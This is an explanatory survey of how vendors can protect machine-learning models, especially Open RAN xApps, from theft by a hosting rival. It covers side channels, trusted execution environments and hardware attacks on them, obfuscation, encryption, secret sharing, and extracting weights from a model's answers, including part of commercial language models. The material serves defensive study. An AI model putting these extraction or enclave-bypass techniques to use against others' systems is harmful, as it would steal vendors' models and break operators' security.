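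All three attacks require physical access to the device. By contrast, the attack in *Cache Telepathy* (Yan et al., 2020) required only a program running on the same processor as the victim. Yan and colleagues monitored the victim's use of the processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs share, to work out the number and size of its matrix multiplications. This narrowed the possible architectures to a short list.

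| Attack | Device | Access | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI NN* (2019) | Two microcontrollers | Probe near the chip | Architecture and weights |
| *Cache Telepathy* (2020) | General-purpose processor | Program sharing the cache | A short list of possible architectures |
| *TPUXtract* (2025) | Google Edge TPU | Probe near the chip | Architecture |
| *BarraCUDA* (2025) | Nvidia Jetson Nano GPU | Probe near the chip | Weights |

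For a model in an Open RAN controller, the cache attack is the most worrying of the four, because another vendor's xApp may run on the same server. Zhao and colleagues also list cache timing and electromagnetic measurements among the ways to extract models from edge computing systems, which place computers near their users instead of in a central data centre. A vendor that learned only the architecture would still have to train its own weights, but it could use the architecture alongside the inputs and outputs it had collected, and would waste less effort on unsuitable designs.

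A host that can read the model from memory has little reason to use side channels. They matter more if the model runs in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to hide memory from the machine's owner but does not necessarily hide timing or emissions.

### How the O-RAN Alliance rates these threats

The O-RAN Alliance's early work on xApp security treated model theft as a minor concern. According to the summary in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, the Alliance's study of the near-real-time controller grouped model alteration, duplication and inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) into one category. The study linked that category to malicious xApps, conflicting xApps and poor isolation between xApps. The summary lists disrupted service, tracked phones and exhausted computing resources as consequences, but not a vendor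 losing its model to a competitor.

The general threat report, in its December 2024 version, gives the subject much more room. It has a separate entry for intellectual property theft, in which a competitor uses a stolen model without paying to develop it. O-RAN ALLIANCE rates each threat by its impact and its likelihood, then combines the two into an overall risk. The impact is high for all the threats below, so the likelihood makes the difference:

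| Threat | Likelihood | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a trained model to replicate it | Low | Medium |
| Extracting a model's architecture and parameters through queries | Low | Medium |
| Deducing a model's structure from energy use and timing | Low | Medium |
| Altering a model's parameters file | Medium | High |
| Reconstructing training data from a model's answers alone | Medium | High |
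| Reconstructing training data with access to the model's weights | Low | Medium |
| Extracting information from a neighbouring container through a side channel | High | High |

Theft is given a low likelihood on the view that it takes great skill. That is reasonable for an outsider who must work from queries or power measurements, but less convincing for a host that already has the file. The low rating also fits poorly with the rating for alteration, because an attacker who alters the parameters file needs access to it, and anyone who can change a file can usually copy it. Copying is harder to notice than alteration, because the model keeps working as before.

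The report's two side-channel ratings differ partly because they use different criteria. It rated the model-specific threat as unlikely because of the skill involved, but based its rating of the general threat between containers on the lack of any existing security requirements. The report also warns that an attacker could use the side effects of shared resources to learn about other xApps on the machine. It lists trained models among the assets that a controller with weak or missing access checks might expose.

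These ratings may already be out of date. The July 2026 announcement describes version 9 of the threat report, which revises the links between some AI threats and the assets they affect. O-RAN ALLIANCE also changed its method so that it records the risk that remains after the applicable security requirements are taken into account.

O-RAN ALLIANCE has added to those requirements since 2024. Its February 2026 update lists authentication, authorization, and model confidentiality and integrity as mandatory. It also requires *energy and latency obfuscation*, which means disguising the power and timing patterns that could reveal a model's structure. One simple way to disguise timing is to make every prediction take as long as the slowest one, but this would use up some of the short time an xApp has to respond. During 2025, the group also strengthened its requirements for isolating containers and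 virtual machines.

Sources disagree about whether the O-RAN specifications require cryptographic signatures on application packages. Riggio writes that they do not, while the February update lists signing by the vendor and checking by the management system as mandatory. The update is the better guide to what the O-RAN Alliance now requires, though an operator should still check what its own products do. A signature shows who made a package and whether anyone has changed it, but it does not prevent the host from reading the model inside.

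A mandatory confidentiality requirement has a similar limit. It can oblige a platform vendor to keep other companies' xApps away from a model, but the same vendor has to enforce it. According to the February update, protections for the software layer between applications and hardware accelerators need further specification, so an owner whose model runs on an accelerator cannot yet rely on the O-RAN specifications to cover the whole path from the file to the chip.

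## Hiding a model from the machine that runs it

On an ordinary machine, vendor B can read vendor A's load predictor from memory while the model runs. Engineers have four main ways to protect the model. They can put it in memory that the machine's owner cannot read, put only part of it there, compute on weights that stay scrambled throughout, or keep the model on vendor A's servers.

Each option replaces trust in B with trust in something else and slows the model down. The delay matters most in Open RAN, where the near-real-time controller has between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to finish its work. A core-network model that predicts load an hour ahead can run with a much longer delay.

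### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor that the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts whatever the protected software writes to memory, with a key the operating system never has. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU.

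Encrypted memory alone would not help vendor A, which cannot see whether B has started a protected machine or an ordinary one. Vendor A therefore holds back the decryption key until the hardware has shown what it is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain the hardware checks behind this. For the load predictor, the whole exchange might go as follows:

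1. Vendor A writes a small program that loads the model and answers requests. When B starts it in a protected virtual machine, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software, which would change if anyone altered a single byte. This step is called *measurement*.
2. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. This is *attestation*. If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU supplies a signed report too.
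3. Vendor A's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the model's decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine.
4. The program decrypts the model in protected memory. B's software sends it the two loads, 60% and 80%, and gets back 66%.

B sees the inputs and the answer but not the weights. 3GPP left the delivery of decryption keys to the vendors, and this exchange would be a sensible way to deliver them.

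The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If B's analytics software ran inside the same virtual machine, it could copy the decrypted model, so vendor A has to write or inspect everything that runs there. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that with TDX this includes a whole operating system. SGX needs only a small software library, but they found it harder to use for complex workloads.

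Key release can also be vulnerable to diverted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the client check a genuine protected machine, then divert the connection to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. A key server with the same flaw could send vendor A's key to a machine other than the one it approved.

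### How much a TEE slows a model down

Recent measurements mostly use large language models, which are far bigger than any model in an Open RAN controller. They compare the same hardware with the protection on and off.

| Study | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, SGX | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, TDX | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 4–8% |
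| Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 GPU with TDX | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200 GPUs with TDX, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same, with standard software settings | 30–40% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) give larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, because they divide by the slower, confidential rate instead of the normal one. In the same tests, requests took 21% longer for the smaller of two models and 27% longer for the larger.

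The range for the B200 is wide because the calculation itself runs at almost full speed, but the processor has to send each instruction to the GPU over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured about 3.5 microseconds per instruction with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. A test program that sent 181 instructions for each step ran 2.4 times slower in confidential mode. When they bundled the instructions to run on the GPU as one unit, the slowdown was only 4%.

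These figures exclude the time taken by attestation and start-up, which happen once rather than with every prediction. *EnclaveX* (2026) presents a system that adds its own attestation layer to a protected virtual machine, and the layer did not slow inference.

Small models need a GPU less, and Chrapek and colleagues found that protected CPUs could be cheaper than protected GPUs for small workloads. They note that the CPUs they tested encrypt their memory, while the H100 does not. Spreading a model over two CPUs worked poorly, though, with an overhead of 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX.

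### Attacks through the memory modules

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard. An attacker who can open the case can fit an *interposer*, a small circuit board that goes between a module and its slot, and watch or disturb the traffic.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that this works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack relies on the encryption producing the same result whenever a program writes the same data to the same address. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. The researchers used this to recover an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine.

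Once they had the key, they could sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. For vendor A, this means the key server could receive a perfect report from an ordinary machine and send that machine the model's key. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes.

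*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), the successor to TEE.fail, describes an interposer built from $159 of parts that makes the memory ignore selected writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor doesn't detect that it is out of date. The attacker needs brief physical access once to install the interposer and can do the rest in software.

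On Intel TDX, the researchers used these missing writes to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory unencrypted, and then put everything back as it was. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They could also start their own machine and replace its fingerprint with that of a trusted program. A stricter, optional TDX mode prevents the debug attack but not the false fingerprint. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

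An earlier attack, Battering RAM, made two memory addresses point to the same physical location. It worked only on the older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | About $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |
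| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 in parts |

Intel repeats in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) notice that it plans no mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop in much the same way. A software update could do little, because the weakness is in the encryption hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and that Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to 1 terabyte. An xApp's model would fit easily in 512 megabytes, so its owner gets the weaker encryption without needing the extra memory.

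How much this matters to vendor A depends on who has physical access to the server. B could fit an interposer at the factory if it sells a complete appliance, but would need help from the operator's staff if it supplies only software and the operator owns the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Some users of TEEs now check where a server is, or accept only processors on an approved list, before they release secrets. An operator could offer its suppliers a similar list.

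### Attacks that need only software

Attacks that run entirely in software are more worrying when the host is the adversary, because a locked server room does not stop them, but chipmakers treat many of them as faults to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. A host that controlled the motherboard's start-up software could stop AMD's processor from setting up its table of memory permissions. The processor would still report that SEV-SNP was working, while the host could read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates.

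AMD also released updates for StackWarp, a flaw that let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, who advises operators to consider turning off hyperthreading on their most sensitive machines. Hyperthreading lets two programs share a processor core.

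Updates help less if the attacker already has the chip's root secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovers the seed behind the chip's attestation key. With that seed, a host could presumably sign reports claiming it had installed the latest updates. Vendor A might therefore do better to refuse keys to that generation of processors altogether.

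The host may also learn about the model without breaking the encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* notice concerns a tool that lets a host track which parts of memory a TDX machine uses. A neural network reads the weights of each layer in turn, so the pattern of memory use could reveal the size of its layers. AMD considers this type of leak a known limitation and out of scope for its own product.

Even with these faults, a TEE makes copying a model much harder than it is on an ordinary machine. Vendor A would need to update its list of acceptable processors and firmware, probably several times a year.

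### Shielding only part of a model

Phones and other small devices often have a TEE on the main processor but not on the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving a whole model from an unprotected GPU into such a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. This slowdown is much larger than the overheads of about 10% on servers because the model loses the use of the GPU, whereas the server figures compare the same processor with and without protection.

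*Partial shielding* is meant to avoid the slowdown. The TEE holds the layers or weights that the designers consider most sensitive, and the GPU runs everything else without protection. Designers have hidden the first layers, the last layers, some in the middle, or the largest weights. They assume that the exposed part is of little use without the hidden one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption against an attacker who uses public models. Companies rarely train an image classifier from nothing. They usually download a model that someone else has trained on millions of images and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little more on their own data. An attacker can often work out which public model they started from. The attack then has three steps:

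1. Copy the exposed layers from the GPU.
2. Fill the gaps with the matching layers of the public model.
3. Train the result on the protected model's answers to a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of examples in the owner's training set.

When the TEE shielded only part of the model, the attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as when it held the whole model. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate. Copies of a partly shielded model were therefore about 90% as accurate as copies of an unprotected one.

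Hiding more layers helps, but the right amount varied so much between models and data sets that an owner would have to run the attack on each model to find it. Hiding only part of a model is difficult because fine-tuning changes weights throughout it, so the private information is already spread across the model when the designers decide what to hide.

Their remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order. The owner leaves the public model as it is and trains small additional pieces, or slices, on the private data. The GPU runs the public model, which anyone could download, and the TEE runs the slices. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as shielding all of it, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier methods that shielded only part of the model.

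TEESlice needs a good public model to start from. Vendor A may not find one for predicting network load, since operators tend to keep their traffic data private. The same shortage would also make the attack harder, because B would have nothing to fill the gaps with.

### Scrambling the exposed layers

Another group of methods puts all the large layers on the GPU but scrambles their weights first. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the TEE sends the GPU altered weights, the GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result. Suppose the TEE multiplies the load predictor's weights by 10. The GPU receives 7 and 3 and returns 7 × 60 + 3 × 80 = 660, which the TEE divides by 10 to get 66.

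B does not know the factor of 10, but it can see that the weights are in the ratio 7 to 3. In a large model with thousands of outputs, the TEE would also shuffle the outputs. If the owner started from a public model, B can look for outputs with similar ratios in that model and undo the shuffle.

Adding a different random number to every weight would hide the ratios, but the TEE would then have to calculate how much those numbers had changed the result, which takes as much computation as running the layer itself. Designers therefore use noise whose effect takes less computation to calculate, such as noise that alters only a few weights or is built from a small number of repeated patterns.

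*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these schemes combine the same four operations: shuffling, scaling and the two forms of noise that need little computation. It presents one attack, Collapse, that defeats all four. The TEE changes its scrambling from time to time, so the attacker records several versions of the same weights, lines them up and works out most of the noise. The attacker then removes the rest with a little training on the model's answers. Collapse produced good copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, three schemes published at leading conferences in 2025.

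Earlier schemes of this type have also been broken. In *GroupCover*, Zhang et al. (2024) recovered about 97% of a model scrambled by an earlier scheme, then proposed a stronger scheme with a 19% overhead. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* had already broken ArrowCloak a month before Collapse. Zhou and colleagues also propose a new scheme, which reduced the accuracy of the copies to roughly what an attacker could get from the model's answers alone. They tested it only against the original Collapse attack and do not claim that it would resist an attack designed to break it. An owner should probably assume that someone will break any scheme of this type during the product's life.

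### Computing on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In most machine-learning uses, a customer encrypts its data and sends it to the model's owner, who runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. This hides the customer's data from the owner. Vendor A instead needs to hide the weights from the company that has the data.

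The difference is easy to miss in the telecoms literature. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) considers homomorphic encryption and several related methods for protecting the network data that Open RAN controllers share with xApps and rApps. An operator could use these methods to hide its measurements from vendor A's xApp, but that would not in itself hide vendor A's model from the platform.

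Vendor A could encrypt the weights instead. Vendor B would multiply the encrypted 0.7 by 60 and the encrypted 0.3 by 80, then add the results to get an encrypted 66. Only vendor A has the key, so vendor B would have to send every answer to vendor A for decryption. If vendor A gave vendor B the key, vendor B could decrypt the weights too.

It is also very slow. Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, with even simple image recognition taking minutes. Encrypted data also takes up far more space. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026), which proposes a rival method for protecting inputs, gives the example of CryptoNets, an older system that turned a 784-byte picture of a handwritten digit into 367.5 megabytes. Packing 4,096 pictures together reduced this to about 92 kilobytes each, but a controller that needs one answer immediately can't wait to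 collect thousands of inputs.

### Splitting the weights between two servers

*Secure multi-party computation* avoids giving any one machine the weights. Vendor A splits each weight into two *shares*, random-looking numbers that add up to the real one, and gives them to two servers that different companies control:

| | Real value | B's share | Second server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for current load | 0.7 | 5.2 | −4.5 |
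| Weight for last week's load | 0.3 | −1.9 | 2.2 |

With loads of 60 and 80, B's server computes 5.2 × 60 − 1.9 × 80 = 160. The second server computes −4.5 × 60 + 2.2 × 80 = −94. Added together, these give the correct answer, 66. B's shares on their own tell it nothing about the weights, because any weight is possible with a suitable second share. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that every share is equally likely.)

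In this version both servers see the loads. If the operator objects to that, it can split the loads into shares too, but then neither server has a complete number to multiply. The usual solution uses a set of random numbers that someone prepares in advance. Say these are 2, 50 and their product, 100, and that each server has only a share of each. To multiply 0.7 by 60, the servers jointly work out and reveal two differences, 0.7 − 2 = −1.3 and 60 − 50 = 10. These do not give away the real values, because nobody knows the random numbers. The product is then

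100 + (−1.3 × 50) + (10 × 2) + (−1.3 × 10) = 42,

which is 0.7 × 60. Each server can compute its share of this sum from what it has. The servers need a fresh set of random numbers for every multiplication.

The servers also have to exchange messages to compute a neural network's non-linear steps, even if both know the inputs. Vendor A must trust the two companies not to combine their shares. Vendor A could run the second server itself, or the operator could, provided the operator doesn't give B access. Chrapek and colleagues consider multi-party computation about as impractical as homomorphic encryption for large language models.

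### Keeping the model on the owner's servers

The simplest way to hide a model from B is to answer B's queries remotely instead of sending B the model. This leaves no special hardware to break, but the operator has to let its data leave the network, and the model becomes unavailable if the connection fails.

Distance adds a delay that no software can remove. Light takes about 1 millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip to a server 500 kilometres away takes at least 5 milliseconds. Routers, encryption and running the model add to the delay.

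*Split inference* runs some layers on B's machine and the rest on vendor A's. This may ease the operator's concerns because the raw data stays in the network, but the intermediate numbers that B's machine sends can still contain information about the inputs. Split inference also still needs at least one round trip to vendor A, and it gives B full access to the layers on its own machine. If vendor A fine-tuned a public model, B could try to fill in the missing layers as it would with partial shielding.

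Some designs combine the two approaches. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of defences, describes HybridTEE, which runs the sensitive parts of a model in a TEE on the phone and the rest in a TEE on a remote server. The whole model runs inside TEEs, but the phone has to wait for the network.

### Which options are fast enough for an xApp

The near-real-time controller's limits rule out some of these options and make others unnecessary. A loop must also collect measurements and act on the result, so the model can use only part of the 10 milliseconds.

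A trusted execution environment (TEE) should be fast enough. Even if protection made a prediction 20% slower, about the upper limit in Chrapek and colleagues' CPU tests, a model that normally took 1 millisecond would take 1.2. On a GPU, protection would add about 0.12 milliseconds to a model that needed ten separate instructions, at the rate Asad and Grunseid measured. A protected processor could run all of a model as small as the interference detectors in earlier Open RAN experiments, so shielding only part of it would add risk without saving much time.

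Homomorphic encryption would almost certainly miss the deadline. If it took 10,000 times as long as normal computation, a 0.1-millisecond prediction would take one second, and B would still have to send the answer to vendor A for decryption. The speed of secret sharing depends more on the network. If a round trip between two servers takes 2 milliseconds and the model needs one exchange for each of four layers, the messages alone take 8 milliseconds. Practical methods often need several exchanges per layer, so they would suit only the slower loops.

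Remote inference can work in a fast loop if vendor A's server is close by, perhaps in the same city. If each loop takes several hundred milliseconds, the server could be in another country.

| Option | What vendor A has to trust | 10-millisecond loop | 1-second loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in a TEE | The chip maker, and whoever can open the server | Yes, if the model is small | Yes |
| Partial shielding | The same, and that the exposed part reveals little | Probably, but with little benefit | Yes |
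| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption method | No | Only for very small models |
| Secret shares on two servers | That the two companies do not combine their shares | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Model on vendor A's servers | Its own security | Only from a nearby site | Yes |

For an xApp, a TEE on the operator's servers is probably the best choice, provided vendor B has no physical access to them. The hourly load predictor doesn't have the xApp's time limit, so vendor A could run it on its own servers if the operator agreed to send the data.

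### A hidden model still gives answers

B must receive the model's predictions whichever method hides the weights, so it can still collect them and train a substitute. Zhao and colleagues note that services that reveal only inputs and outputs have some built-in protection but remain open to extraction.

Vendor A can watch for this more easily when the model runs on its own servers, where it can count B's queries and look for odd ones. Inside a TEE on B's machine, vendor A's program could keep a count and stop at a limit, but B might restart it from an old copy of the saved count. To prevent that, the program would need to check in with vendor A regularly.

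A limit also has to allow normal use. An operator that wants hourly predictions for 1,000 areas needs 24,000 answers a day, so B could collect more than 700,000 in a month without making any unusual requests.

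## Rebuilding a model from its answers

Vendor B may be able to copy vendor A's model from the predictions it collects, depending partly on what kind of copy it wants.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three aims in copying a model: accuracy (being right), fidelity (giving the original's answers, right or wrong) and *functional equivalence*. Functional equivalence is the strictest form of fidelity, in which the copy matches the original on every possible input, including those that would never occur in practice.

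A functionally equivalent copy may still have different weights from the original. Each sum in a network's layer, together with the non-linear step after it, is a *neuron*. In the most common type of network, doubling every term in a neuron's sum and halving the weights applied to its output leaves all the network's answers unchanged. An attacker who sees only the answers can't tell the two versions apart, but either one serves the attacker equally well.

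Some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues construct one that returns zero except in a tiny region of its input space, which an attacker has to find. If the network is nine neurons wide and each input can take 256 values, the search takes roughly 17 million queries. Adding three neurons to the width multiplies that number by 256. Ordinary trained networks rarely behave this way, so exact attacks may work on them.

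### Solving for the weights of a simple model

*Logistic regression* is one of the simplest models that produce a probability. Suppose vendor A sells one that predicts whether an area will be congested in an hour. It uses two features: x₁ is how far the load is above its usual level, and x₂ is the spare capacity in neighbouring areas. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

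p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Anyone who receives p can undo the squeezing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each answer therefore gives the customer one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, as long as no input merely repeats information from the others.

Say the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0.5. A customer who doesn't know this sends three inputs:

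| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What this equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b |

The first row gives b ≈ 0.5 directly. Subtracting b from the other two gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996. The small error comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimal places, and more digits would reduce it.

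*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that models on commercial services could be copied from their answers, and much of the later research builds on it. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values with their predictions. The researchers trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's, then extracted them using only the prediction services. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested.

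| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so copying the larger of its two models cost about 15 cents. The number of queries needed depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so an owner who spent heavily on collecting data gets no extra protection.

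For some models, Amazon also turned raw numeric inputs into features by sorting them into ranges. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of those ranges by changing one input at a time and watching for a jump in the answer. The edges came from the training data, so they also revealed something about its distribution.

Decision trees need a different method, because a tree sorts inputs through a series of questions and gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same end point. The researchers used the confidence value to identify each end point. When a small change to one input produced a different value, they knew they had crossed one of the tree's dividing lines.

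### When the model returns only a label

Withholding the probability makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it. Suppose vendor A's model returns only "congested" or "not congested", depending on whether the probability is above 0.5. The answer changes where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, which is at x₁ = −0.25 when x₂ is 0, and at x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ is 0. Each query can halve the range left to search for one of these points, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

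From the two points, the customer learns that w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b, so the weights and the constant are in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1. The answer at (0, 0) shows that b is positive. The ratio and the sign of b are enough to reproduce every label but not the probabilities, since doubling all three numbers would change the probabilities without changing the labels.

Lowd and Meek published this method in 2005 and applied it to spam filters. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving for the model's parameters from its output probabilities. They needed only 827 queries when they trained a new model on the labels and accepted a copy that agreed with the original on just over 99% of inputs.

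### Exact recovery of small neural networks

A neural network doesn't reduce to a set of linear equations, but it is made of linear pieces. Most research on exact recovery concerns networks that use the *ReLU*, a non-linear step that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

output = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1

When 2x₁ − x₂ is below 4, the output stays at 1. Above that, it rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂. Someone who varied the inputs gradually would see a sharp bend where the neuron switches on. The two changes in slope, 6 and −3, are in the same ratio as the hidden weights, 2 and −1. A larger network has many neurons, and each produces a bend that shows the ratio of its weights.

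The attacker cannot tell from the bend alone which side of it the neuron is active on, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend by the same amount and differ only by a straight line, which other neurons could be contributing. In the one-neuron example, the flat side shows where the neuron is inactive, but in a real network the attacker has to work out the signs of the weights separately. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate its output and move on to the next.

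Jagielski and colleagues used these bends to recover networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks by treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. The attack recovered a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and constants) in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. But the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

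Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a much faster way to get the signs of the weights. They reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already had the weights apart from their signs, and that the existing method of getting weights without their signs rarely worked past the third layer.

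Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues fixed several causes of that failure and carried out a complete attack on networks with eight layers of eight neurons. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's across 73% of the input space. One of these networks, which recognises handwritten digits, has fewer than 7,000 parameters. It is much smaller than the network Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had already recovered, so depth appears to be a bigger obstacle than the number of weights.

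Other researchers have tried to do the same with labels alone. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first such attack on ReLU networks, tested on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. A faster method followed in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that it could still take exponential time. Some neurons are almost always active, so the attacker rarely sees them switch off, and finding a case where they do gets exponentially harder in deeper layers. They propose working out the missing weights from the next layer.

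The same three researchers later completed a label-only attack on ordinary trained networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports copying networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to recognise digits or items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers, not pictures, so agreement on real images could be higher or lower.

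Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but that assumption is becoming less important. In a *convolutional* network, the usual kind for images, each neuron receives only a small patch of the input, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, used this pattern to recover the architecture of every network they tested, since the size of the patch and the distance between neighbouring patches reveal much of the layer's design. For one small network, the complete recovery took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes, and finding the architecture required no queries beyond those needed for the weights.

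The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy outside a laboratory. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any input, that the model returns its raw output, and that the computer calculates this output with 64-bit precision. Many deployed models use rounded weights, and some products reject inputs that make no physical sense. The smaller interference detector in the Open RAN experiments has 6,546 parameters, about as many as the digit network that Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues copied. Its size may not protect it, but rounding and input checks might well stop an exact attack.

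### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of weights and use a different architecture, the *transformer*, but Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, perhaps a few thousand, into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. There are far more scores than internal numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. If a model had two internal numbers and a vocabulary of five words, any two lists of scores that weren't multiples of each other would be enough to build every other list by scaling and adding. An attacker can collect many lists and count how many are needed to build the rest, which gives the number of internal numbers. The same lists also determine the last layer, except for an unknown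 mixing of the internal numbers.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' hidden dimensions, the number of internal values passed between layers, were 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They did not recover any of the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, so nobody could have used their results to run a copy of any of the models. A competitor would still have learned something about the models' size.

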